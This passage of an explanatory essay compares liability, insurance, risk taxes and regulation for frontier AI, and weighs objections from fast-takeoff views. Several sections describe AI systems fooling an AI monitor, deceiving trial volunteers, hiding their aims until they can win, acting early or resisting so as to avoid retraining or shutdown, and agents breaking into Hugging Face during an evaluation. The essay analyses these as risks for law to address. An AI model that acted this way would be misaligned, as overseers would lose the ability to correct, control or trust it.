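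The constitutional limit on the size of awards is a separate obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy due process, the guarantee of fair legal treatment. At nine times compensation, the clinical-trial plaintiffs could collect $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of Weil's figure. Weil points to some precedents for much higher multiples. He also told AXRP that part of the Court's concern is fair warning, which a statute could give companies. That is a reasonable answer to part of the problem, but a multiple of 200 would still be hard to defend, and the multiples for rarer near misses are even higher.

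### Pricing a disaster that did not happen

A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent would cut the clinical-trial award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, and he accepts that people who study AI disagree deeply about how likely catastrophe is.

He proposes to base the estimate on tests of the model, taking one route to catastrophe at a time. Evaluators would estimate the chance that the system could follow a given route, and then the chance that it would if it could. A 10 percent chance that it could carry out a devastating attack, multiplied by a 2 percent chance that it would try, gives the 0.2 percent in his example. The total expected harm over all the routes is a minimum, because evaluators will not think of everything. The estimate could be far too low if the system behaves differently during tests,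 and the clinical-trial system had already fooled the AI monitoring it.

Weil makes two replies to people who doubt that jurors could estimate the risk. He told AXRP that jurors don't need to be accurate as long as their errors don't lean consistently one way, because a company deciding whether to release a system responds to the award it expects on average. He also argues that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, while a regulator has to make one before anything has gone wrong.

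His own rules weaken the second reply. The jury must estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company made its decision, so it may not raise the figure just because an accident followed. Evaluators can still learn from the accident which routes to examine, and it can help them work out what the company should have known, but the jury's advantage over a regulator is smaller than it first appears.

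### Companies that remove only the near misses

A developer that has to pay for near misses could eliminate them without removing the underlying danger. Engineers might train the clinical-trial system never to deceive volunteers without changing whatever made it prone to deceiving people. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, and it is one of the failures he worries about.

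His formula guards against it mainly through its elasticities. If the cheapest ways to prevent an injury would do little about the larger danger, courts would award little in punitive damages for that injury. Companies also can't reduce the punitive damages they expect to pay just by making near misses rarer. Suppose the engineers' fix halves the expected compensable harm but leaves the 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe unchanged. Half as many cases reach court, but the punitive award in each one doubles, so the expected total remains $2 billion.

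This protection disappears if juries use Weil's shortcut and count only the harm actually done. Each award then stays the same size, so a company that halves the number of cases also halves its bill. Weil acknowledges that even with the full formula, a company that eliminated all its compensable harms would escape punitive damages. A company that eliminated almost all of them would face awards too large to pay, so it would largely escape them too.

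Developers can also avoid finding out about near misses. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, because a record of worrying test results gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew. Strict liability helps only a little, because evidence of guilt can still expose the company to punitive damages. Under Weil's version, such evidence would cost the company more, because the damages would account for the catastrophe it points to.

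Hanson's formula creates the opposite incentive, because negligent monitoring is one of the eight conditions and would triple the damages in the example above. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer fails to look for and report harmful incidents, or to hire independent investigators. These penalties would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so a company that expected its incidents to stay hidden might still prefer not to look for them. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability alone can solve this problem.

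The most dangerous systems may also be the best at leaving no evidence. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Weil that the scheme catches an AI that does something sinister but isn't capable enough to get away with it. Weil answered that a capable system might not mind being caught if it had already achieved a narrow goal, and that others might try to take over and fail. But he agreed that where developers expect near misses to be rare, the threat of liability would probably not deter them enough.

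### Trout's alternative

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, would charge companies before anyone is hurt. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he shares the worries about due process and expects courts' estimates of risk to be erratic. He adds that incidents correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find, and that an award based on such a loose connection would give companies only a vague idea of what to fix. Companies might then decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety research.

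Weil sees some of this vagueness as an advantage. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, so he wants the companies, which have most of the expertise, to work out what to fix. That argument is stronger against detailed regulation than against Trout, who also lets the companies choose their safety measures.

Under Trout's plan, any developer training a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, the government would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. The government then pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, people maximise their expected payment by answering honestly if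 they think most others will too. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answer when setting its fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

Trout describes the fee as a tax on risk. Weil told AXRP that he likes such taxes in general but prefers liability for AI, because nobody can reliably measure a system's danger before release and a tax on size alone would treat careful and careless developers alike. Trout's survey is meant to supply that measurement, though he acknowledges that the method needs more testing. If the survey worked, the fee would affect a company before training began, even if the system never produced a near miss. The fee might still lag behind a fast takeoff, because Trout suggests running the survey about once a year and fixing the fees until the next one. A company could therefore pay for months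 based on estimates made before the takeoff started.

He has also proposed a liability scheme, modelled on the one for nuclear power, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It would make developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Weil is also interested in near misses, but he opposes such limits. He argues that capping a nuclear operator's liability does little damage because regulators know how to make a plant safe. In his view, regulators don't know how to make advanced AI safe, so he wants the companies and their insurers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes.

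### Takeoff and national borders

A near-miss rule could make companies more careful before any near miss happened, as long as they knew about the rule in time. Courts can't announce a rule in advance, because they can only decide the cases that reach them. Weil therefore thinks a legislature would have to act first in a hard (fast) takeoff.

The rule would also have to apply wherever companies build advanced AI. Hanson's post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." That is notable support from someone so pessimistic about AI, but the condition is demanding. A developer could move to a country without the rule, or lose a race to a rival already there. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States, China and other countries would enforce one another's tort judgments, but he admits that it may not be feasible.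 If governments took over their AI companies, the rule might stop working even in countries that had adopted it. A government can usually refuse to let people sue it, and Weil doubts that officials would respond to damages as companies do.

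## The view that regulators should lead and courts support them

Many people who share Weil's worries about AI would rather have regulators lead, through safety rules, inspections and perhaps licences, with liability lawsuits in a supporting role. They argue partly that courts are slow, but much of their case would hold even if courts were fast.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) set out what is now economists' standard way to compare liability with regulation. He asked four questions about any dangerous activity: whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system would cost to run. These questions predate frontier AI but fit it well.

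The best argument for liability is usually that companies know their own risks better than regulators do. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm from Northgate's agent, which can reach other companies' networks, but only $50,000 from another developer's model, which just summarises documents. A regulator who can't tell the two apart has to require the test of both or neither, and either choice is wrong for one of them. If each company knows its own risks and has to pay for the harm it causes, Northgate will run the test and the other developer won't.

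AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is an argument for relying on liability. The argument works best for strict liability, where a court only has to measure the harm. In a negligence case, the court also has to decide which precautions the developer should have taken, so it faces much the same problem as a regulator. Existing law relies mainly on negligence, so it gets only part of the benefit of what developers know.

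The next two questions favour regulation. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, but a regulator can require precautions regardless of what the developer could pay afterwards. Developers may also escape lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose AI it was.

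Liability normally costs less to run than regulation, because a court examines a company's conduct only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check it whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell (2012) makes this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. This advantage matters a great deal for driving, because no agency could inspect every trip. It probably matters much less for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies build. Both inspecting these companies and taking them to trial would require expensive experts.

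The answers therefore depend on the harm. Harrow knows it has been hurt, can probably find out by whom, and wants a sum that Northgate can pay, so a lawsuit fits its case well. A lawsuit would be a poor way to prevent an engineered pandemic. Shavell thought society already followed roughly this division, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Shavell (1984) found in a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, that neither method is always better and that using both generally beats using one. Weil and his opponents would both use some of each, but they disagree about which to rely on more when the possible harm is enormous.

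### Tort law as a gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They call tort law's role "important, albeit subsidiary", partly because when they wrote in May 2024, the United States had little regulation of frontier AI and tort law already covered a lot.

Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate this with three invented cases. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells an agent to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that he couldn't have built alone. They think the developer could plausibly be liable in all three. The third case seems the least certain, because some courts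 have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states differ on the question.

The same article explains why this coverage isn't enough. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they think making it pay in full would be unfair, so the law can become more lenient as the damage grows. Other harms don't fit a lawsuit. If someone uses AI to flood an election with false stories, no voter has suffered the kind of injury that tort law normally compensates. And when a harm is spread over many people in different states, suing may not be practical.

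Developers may also misjudge their own models. Suppose five companies could each make $80 million by releasing similar models, and each model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected damages from each release are $200 million, so no company should go ahead. But the companies estimate the risk at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent. The most optimistic company expects to pay only $50 million in damages, so it releases its model while the other four hold back. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize wins the auction and pays too much. A regulation can require every developer to take a precaution, whatever the developer's own estimate of the risk.

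Supporters of this view would keep tort law even under strong regulation. Courts can judge a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than one agency, although industries have long lobbied legislatures to restrict lawsuits.

### Weil's case against relying on regulators

Weil published a reply that August. He argued that an agency would have to write and keep updating rules for a technology that the companies understand better. Some rules would clearly be worth having, but he expects companies facing strict liability to take those precautions anyway. The agency would make a difference in the harder cases, where it is most likely to get the rules wrong. It would also have to decide before anything had failed, although the rule against judging in hindsight limits how much a jury gains by deciding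 later.

Weil's more distinctive argument is that strict liability would encourage safety research. Regulation is good at making companies follow established practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer that discovered a better method would save money by using it. Negligence law gives a weaker incentive, because a company can usually defend itself by showing that it did what careful companies already do.

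This argument is strong against an agency that hands out checklists but weaker against a licensing agency, which could refuse permission until a developer had shown that its system was safe. The agency wouldn't need to know how to make the system safe. In his 2025 essay, Weil answers that such an agency would need to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts disagree about both, and that once it had approved a system, the developer would have little reason to keep improving it. Liability for ordinary compensation requires no prior agreement about the danger, because a company pays for the harm that actually happens. But Weil's punitive damages for near misses depend on an estimate of the danger.

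Weil's proposed insurance requirement would also restrain over-confident developers. In the example of the five companies, an insurer that put the risk at 2 percent would charge at least $200 million, and the optimistic company would have to drop its plans. Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. It gives insurers much of the power that a licensing agency would have, and they may not be able to use it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think insurers control their customers' behaviour less than people suppose, and that insurers may be unable to cover such uncertain and extreme risks. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that one form of strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect because of its effects on insurance.

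Weil also has to defend strict liability against the objection that it would suppress useful technology. Ramakrishnan considers a developer that gives away a model that finds security flaws. If criminals used the model to do $50 million of damage while defenders used it to prevent $500 million, the developer might have to pay the $50 million under strict liability but would receive nothing from the defenders. Negligence law lets a court take the benefits into account. Weil would hold the developer liable and subsidise the benefits separately. That could work, but officials would have to estimate a new model's benefits, and Weil doubts that they can estimate its risks.

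The two also disagree about what negligence law covers. Weil expects courts to ask how carefully a company built a system, but not whether it should have built it. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use, and Ramakrishnan expects courts to treat a dangerous AI model in a similar way. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. If he is right, courts can use negligence law to punish some reckless releases without any new statute, but only after the release has hurt someone.

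### What liability cannot reach

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges gaps in his own approach, beginning with safety research. Such research is a public good because other companies can use a discovery without paying for it. If a project costs $300 million and would save each of five developers $100 million in expected damages, it is worth $500 million to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone. This weakens his claim that strict liability would encourage new research, since liability would encourage only research that pays for itself within one company. Weil would use prizes and public funding for the rest.

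Other harms have causes too remote for a lawsuit. In his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that injures people. Meta would have contributed to the injuries, but no court could plausibly hold it liable. Weil thinks this might justify regulating the open release of models directly. He also agrees that lawsuits won't deal with election interference, or with catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce a near miss first.

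Americans injured by a foreign developer's AI can sue, but they may collect nothing if the developer has no substantial assets in the United States. Damages also only weakly restrain officials, who could misuse the systems they bought even if the leading AI companies remained private. Weil suggests that governments may need "law-following AI", systems designed to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. He would also accept some security rules, with direct government help, because a company may be unable to keep out another country's hackers.

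Only some of these gaps are reasons to put regulators in charge. Developers can move abroad to escape a regulator as well as a court, and Weil points out that nationalising the AI companies would undermine most regulation too. Safety research needs money more than rules. Regulators have a clearer advantage where the causes are remote or a catastrophe might come without warning, because they can act without an injured plaintiff.

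### How rules and lawsuits reinforce each other

Suppose a statute had required Northgate to test whether its agent would break into other companies' computers, and Northgate had skipped the test. If the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of harm, a court would often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Harrow would then need much less expert testimony about what a careful developer does. Northgate would risk damages as well as a fine, and the threat of damages is especially useful when inspectors might miss the violation.

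California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols and report certain incidents. A written protocol could help a plaintiff show that a company ignored its own standards, even where these laws don't require specific precautions.

Lawsuits can help regulators in return. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that private lawyers' investigations had helped to start some car recalls. An AI regulator could likewise learn from documents that a company had to hand over in a lawsuit, unless the parties settled first and kept the documents confidential.

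Lawyers disagree about how far obeying the rules should protect a company from liability. By default, compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a plaintiff can still argue that the company should have done more. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes an economic case for stronger protection. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of an unpredictable judgment can discourage companies from doing things that benefit society. If a regulator can assess a company's risks beforehand, compliance should sometimes block lawsuits and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

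Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of applying this to AI. A company that can't be sued once it meets the standard has less reason to exceed it, and safety practices could stop improving while they are still primitive. Complete protection makes most sense when regulators already know what adequate safety requires. They don't know this for frontier AI, so the case for partial protection is stronger.

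### How their positions have changed

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about timing. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, four months after the joint article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he writes that such capabilities "are now emerging". He notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

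He now considers advance regulation "urgently required". He still defends negligence law as the best basis for lawsuits, but he thinks liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" because it discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. He wants the law to require those investigations and to empower officials or independent experts to check them. This also changes how the knowledge test applies to AI. Developers may know more than regulators, but if each discovery makes them easier to sue, they will learn less than they could.

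Weil has not moved towards regulation in the same way. Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil again argues for strict liability for frontier AI. Weil also doesn't think compulsory insurance could replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, told California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little to insure.

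Both sides have nevertheless supported research on insurance. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where van der Merwe and Anderljung worked when they wrote the 2024 article, supported Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), and Anderljung and Weil both gave early guidance. Trout gives a contact address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but states that the company did not fund the study. One option he proposes is to require developers to insure against catastrophes rather than routine accidents, preferably through a specialised insurer or one that they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the developer and covering only its own risks.

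## The view that a fast takeoff would outrun the law

Lawsuits, insurance and licences restrain a company only if someone has time to use them and the company still has to obey. People who expect a fast takeoff often doubt that either condition would hold. Two of the best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) considers that thesis unproven.

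Yudkowsky supports using law to prevent harm from AI, but he objects to law that waits for harm to happen. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he asks for a treaty that would gather the chips used for the largest AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. The treaty would have to apply everywhere, because closing one company would only send its customers, chips and researchers to another.

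Such law could fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others:

- **No case finishes in time.** A legislature could settle the rules before the first case.
- **No near miss occurs**, because the first serious failure is final or a capable system hides its aims until it can win. Governments would have to limit what companies build, or someone would have to find a way to detect hidden aims.
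- **The decisive progress happens inside a company**, where no outsider is hurt and nobody can sue. Officials would need incident reports and the power to investigate.
- **The leading company or its AI grows too powerful for anyone to make it obey.** The law would have to act before then, or give the AI a reason to keep the peace.
- **The government takes over the project** and is immune from damages. Other branches of government would have to restrain it.

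A fast takeoff directly causes only the shortage of time. It makes the other failures more likely, but each could also happen in a takeoff that lasted ten years.

### No case finishes in time

Weil, who wants tort law at the centre of AI governance, concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that in a hard takeoff there "won't be time for early AI liability cases" to get through the courts and lead companies to expect liability. If Harrow and Northgate were still exchanging documents when the takeoff ended, no court would have decided whether strict liability applies, and every other developer would have gone through the takeoff without knowing.

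The concession covers only rules that judges make case by case, so Weil wants a legislature to act first. He said on the AXRP podcast that the scheme could then work without any company ever paying. Compulsory insurance would depend even less on how fast courts move, because a developer would need a policy before training or releasing a system.

A company in a race might still ignore the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits every player, whoever causes it. In a simplified version, a developer gains W if it deploys first and L if a rival does. Either deployment carries a probability q of a catastrophe that would cost the developer C:

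Deploy first: W − qC

Let the rival deploy: L − qC

The difference is W − L, however large C is, which the paper calls the "cancellation effect". If the company that deploys also expects to pay damages of X, the difference falls to W − L − X, because the company would not owe those damages if its rival deployed instead. The paper concludes that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction, because a developer cannot tell beforehand whether a failure would be small enough to end in court, and small and large failures have the same underlying cause. Yudkowsky would dispute that they have the same cause, and X does little to deter a developer that expects to be beyond the reach of any court by the time damages are due.

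Courts already have trouble keeping up with AI at its current pace. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, describes the copyright lawsuit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the case file had more than 1,300 entries, and the trial court was still far from a decision. Meanwhile companies had invested so much in AI that a judge would find it very hard to rule that training on copyrighted text is illegal, so delay can determine the outcome of a case before the court rules. Wilf-Townsend thinks judges could move faster if they gave more weight to a prompt answer and less to further fact-finding. Slow courts are a problem in any takeoff, but in a slow one their rulings might still come in time to affect some later systems.

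### The first serious failure is final

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets one real attempt at superintelligence, even if the takeoff is not instant. He compares this situation to the defence of France. From 1929 the French built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War, but in 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest. Although the invasion was gradual, France had no time to learn from the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

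Another of his examples is the Viking 1 probe on Mars. Its engineers could correct mistakes by sending it new software, until a 1982 update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. After that, no correction could reach it. Courts and regulators also exist partly to correct mistakes, but they could not correct a mistake that had disabled them.

Engineers normally learn from small failures, but Yudkowsky expects the lessons from weaker AIs to be misleading. People can safely experiment only on an AI that can't kill them, and an AI that reasons well will know whether it can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The same objection applies to near-miss damages, because courts would see only the AIs that misbehaved before they were able to kill people.

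Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They expect any disaster that people survive to come from a much less capable AI, and they doubt that people would draw the right lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they needed to quickly build a better AI to defend against it. They point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous in laboratories, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

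This second argument is about politics, which requires much more agreement than a lawsuit does. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that people define a warning shot circularly, as an event that convinces them of the danger. Harrow only has to persuade one jury that Northgate's agent wrecked its compressors and that Northgate is liable. Northgate could then owe a large sum even if the incident didn't worry the public.

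The harder problem for the courts is finding out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. Harrow's lawyers could discover what Northgate's managers knew about the agent, but perhaps not whether its flaw was harmless or could lead to something far worse.

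### Whether near misses would come first

In *Foom Liability*, Hanson replies that the disaster needs so many things to go wrong that partial failures should be much more common. This argument weakens as each failure becomes more likely. Suppose a disaster requires eight things to go wrong, each with an independent 50 percent chance, and a near miss is a case in which exactly six or seven do. There would be 36 near misses for every disaster, so the chance that a near miss came first would be about 97 percent. If each failure had a 90 percent chance, there would be only about 1.2 near misses for every disaster, and the chance that a near miss came first would fall to 55 percent.

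The conditions may not be independent either. An AI that can hide its plans from its owners is more likely to be able to resist them. If the same ability satisfies several conditions, a system will tend to fail early or succeed completely, so Hanson's near misses will be rare.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also treats a fast catastrophe, meaning one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks, as a chain of conditions that must all hold. The paper argues that if an AI has to invent something in the physical world, the need to test its ideas there rules out a fast catastrophe, no matter how intelligent the AI is. The main exception is an attack that happens entirely on computers. Another is a dangerous system that people have already built, with only a narrow authorisation step keeping the AI from using it. Physical experiments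 would presumably leave more traces and injure more people, so near misses seem most likely when a catastrophe develops slowly, which is when legal institutions need them least.

Weil offers a different reason to expect failed attempts. An AI that waits for a better chance to seize power risks having its developers retrain it first and change its goals, so it might act early and fail. He told AXRP that even if one system would never produce a near miss, a slightly different one might, so developers would still have some reason to be careful. But an AI doesn't have to act early if it expects its goals to survive retraining or expects to be far more capable within weeks, so a fast takeoff would make waiting more attractive.

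A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the real disagreement is about how much people can learn from earlier systems, and that the essay doesn't settle it. A slow takeoff would help by giving developers more weak systems to study and more time to do so, but it would not rule out a system that behaved well for ten years and then behaved badly.

Weil concedes that liability works poorly for risks where developers expect few near misses, and he told a reader of his article that he was not sure any politically viable policy would do much about them. He told AXRP that if a company released a system that everyone had good reason to think safe and it killed everyone, only an outright ban would have helped. Yudkowsky, who advocates such a ban, would agree.

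### Nobody outside the company is hurt

Suppose Northgate never sells its agent but uses it to design a better one, which designs a better one, and so on, and nobody outside the company is harmed. An ordinary tort claim requires a victim, so nobody in Harrow's position could sue, and there would be no injury for near-miss damages to multiply. Some newer laws do apply to internal deployment.

Internal work can still hurt outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR. Even then, a law meant to bring such events to light may miss them. The European Union's AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to one of the following:

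- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that harm to property or the environment is the only part of the Act's definition of an incident that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on American law and policy, says companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants incident reporting to be mandatory.

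Companies can keep secrets in a slow takeoff too, but a fast one would give outsiders fewer chances to discover them. If Northgate releases a new model every six months, customers would get about ten versions during a five-year takeoff, while a five-month takeoff could begin and end between two releases.

### Too powerful to obey

AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* argues that competition and liability can restrain AI the way they restrain companies, as Hanson believes, only if AI systems follow the legal order "instead of bypassing, hijacking, or destroying it altogether". The article illustrates Hanson's view with a household robot that stabs its owner instead of loading a knife into the dishwasher. The owner can sue the manufacturer and buy another brand, but these remedies would fail if AI systems had dismantled the courts.

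Hanson expects AI to improve through many small advances spread across many companies, so no system should get far enough ahead to outrun the law. AISafety.info replies that even smooth progress may have a tipping point, when many AI systems become able to take power by working together. A slow takeoff could therefore also end with AI that nobody can force to obey the law. Speed matters more if one developer pulls ahead, because in a fast takeoff its rivals would have little time to catch up.

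A company could become too powerful for the law to govern before its AI did. One reader of Weil's article wrote that a company that knew its AI could kill millions would become a geopolitical superpower and might care less about national laws. For a while, though, such a company would still need electricity, chips and staff in some country, and that country's police could reach all three.

Hanson also argued that powerful AIs would respect human property because they would need the same law to deal with one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a single AI might come to dominate, although they call this a hard question. If there were many AIs, they argue, those AIs could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's. They point out that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. "Humans did not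 respect the property rights of dodo birds," they write, nor until fairly recently those of many people from other cultures. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge an AI's honesty by how it treated humans.

They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They say the arrangement wouldn't last, but don't claim to know when the human residents would take over. The comparison is fair if the gap between AI and people becomes that large, but we can learn little from it about the years before then, when people could still shut down data centres or fight back. The most developed proposal for using law to keep the peace is about those years.

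### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. Under current law the AI is property, so its owner can switch it off or retrain it. The owner has good reason to do so, and the AI has good reason to resist. They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below are invented, with the humans' listed first.

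| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each get 1.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't reliably help either, since people can't credibly promise to honour it as AI becomes more capable. The two sides could sign a contract not to destroy each other, but if either side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it.

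Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and bring tort claims, as corporations do. An AI might cure a kind of cancer in return for computing time that it could use for its own goals. Courts would enforce the bargain if either side cheated. Suppose each side expects such deals to be worth 10 over the years, but only if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 13 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 5. With these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better to fight, so trade makes peace stable only if each side already trusts the other to choose it.

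The rights would also make punishment useful. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), by the same authors, argues that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could fine it for buying weapons or improving its own design. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that current law places duties on persons, and an AI is not a person, so it is unclear how an AI could break the law at all. Any rule that punishes AIs would have to fill this gap.

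Salib agreed in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* that the model covers only AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but not so strong that they have nothing to fear from people. An AI that could win a war almost without losses would get a payoff of about 5 in the table whatever humans did. It would keep the peace only if trade was worth more than 2 to it.

People might have something to sell even to an AI that was better at everything. If the AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research, it should pay someone $200 to spend five hours on bookkeeping that it could do itself in one. Salib and Goldstein think this advantage could last a long time, but acknowledge that the incentives they describe fail if it disappears. When a reader asked in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, they replied that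 much depends on whether people keep such an advantage. An AI would also compare what people can sell it with what it could do with the land and energy they use. Yudkowsky expects that comparison to go badly for people. In a footnote to *Irretrievability*, he argues that AIs able to bargain well with one another would do better collectively if they didn't spare the Earth or its sunlight.

A fast takeoff would seriously weaken this proposal. The promise of years of trade keeps the peace only if both sides expect the trade to last. If the AI will be able to defeat humans easily six months from now, it has little reason to value a long partnership, and humans who know this have a reason to attack now. Legislatures would also have to grant the rights before the takeoff, when most voters would still regard the systems as software.

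### The government takes over

A government might seize the leading project because it feared a rival country or the company itself. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main law that lets people sue the United States government for damages, excludes punitive damages and claims over officials' policy judgments. So Weil's near-miss damages would not apply to a federal project unless Congress included it.

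Courts can still issue some orders against officials who are immune from damages. Wilf-Townsend notes that a federal judge quickly blocked the Department of Defense's attempt to label the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic knew what the department had done and could show how it was hurt, while people outside a secret government project might know nothing about it.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve the executive branch's most important AI systems, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. If a few systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who runs the department. The author has also argued for law-following AI in government. Congress would need both measures even in a slow takeoff, because a government can misuse a system that took decades to build.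 In a fast takeoff, officials could be using a far more capable system before Congress had held a single hearing on it.

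## Whether lawsuits are arriving before loss of control

The forecast that legal action would come before loss of control has held so far. Families were suing chatbot companies well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, people have been able to stop every AI system that misbehaved. It is harder to show that the early lawsuits helped, because most concern conversations with vulnerable users and none prevented the break-in.

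### Deaths, self-harm and violence

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the company had been negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a product. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

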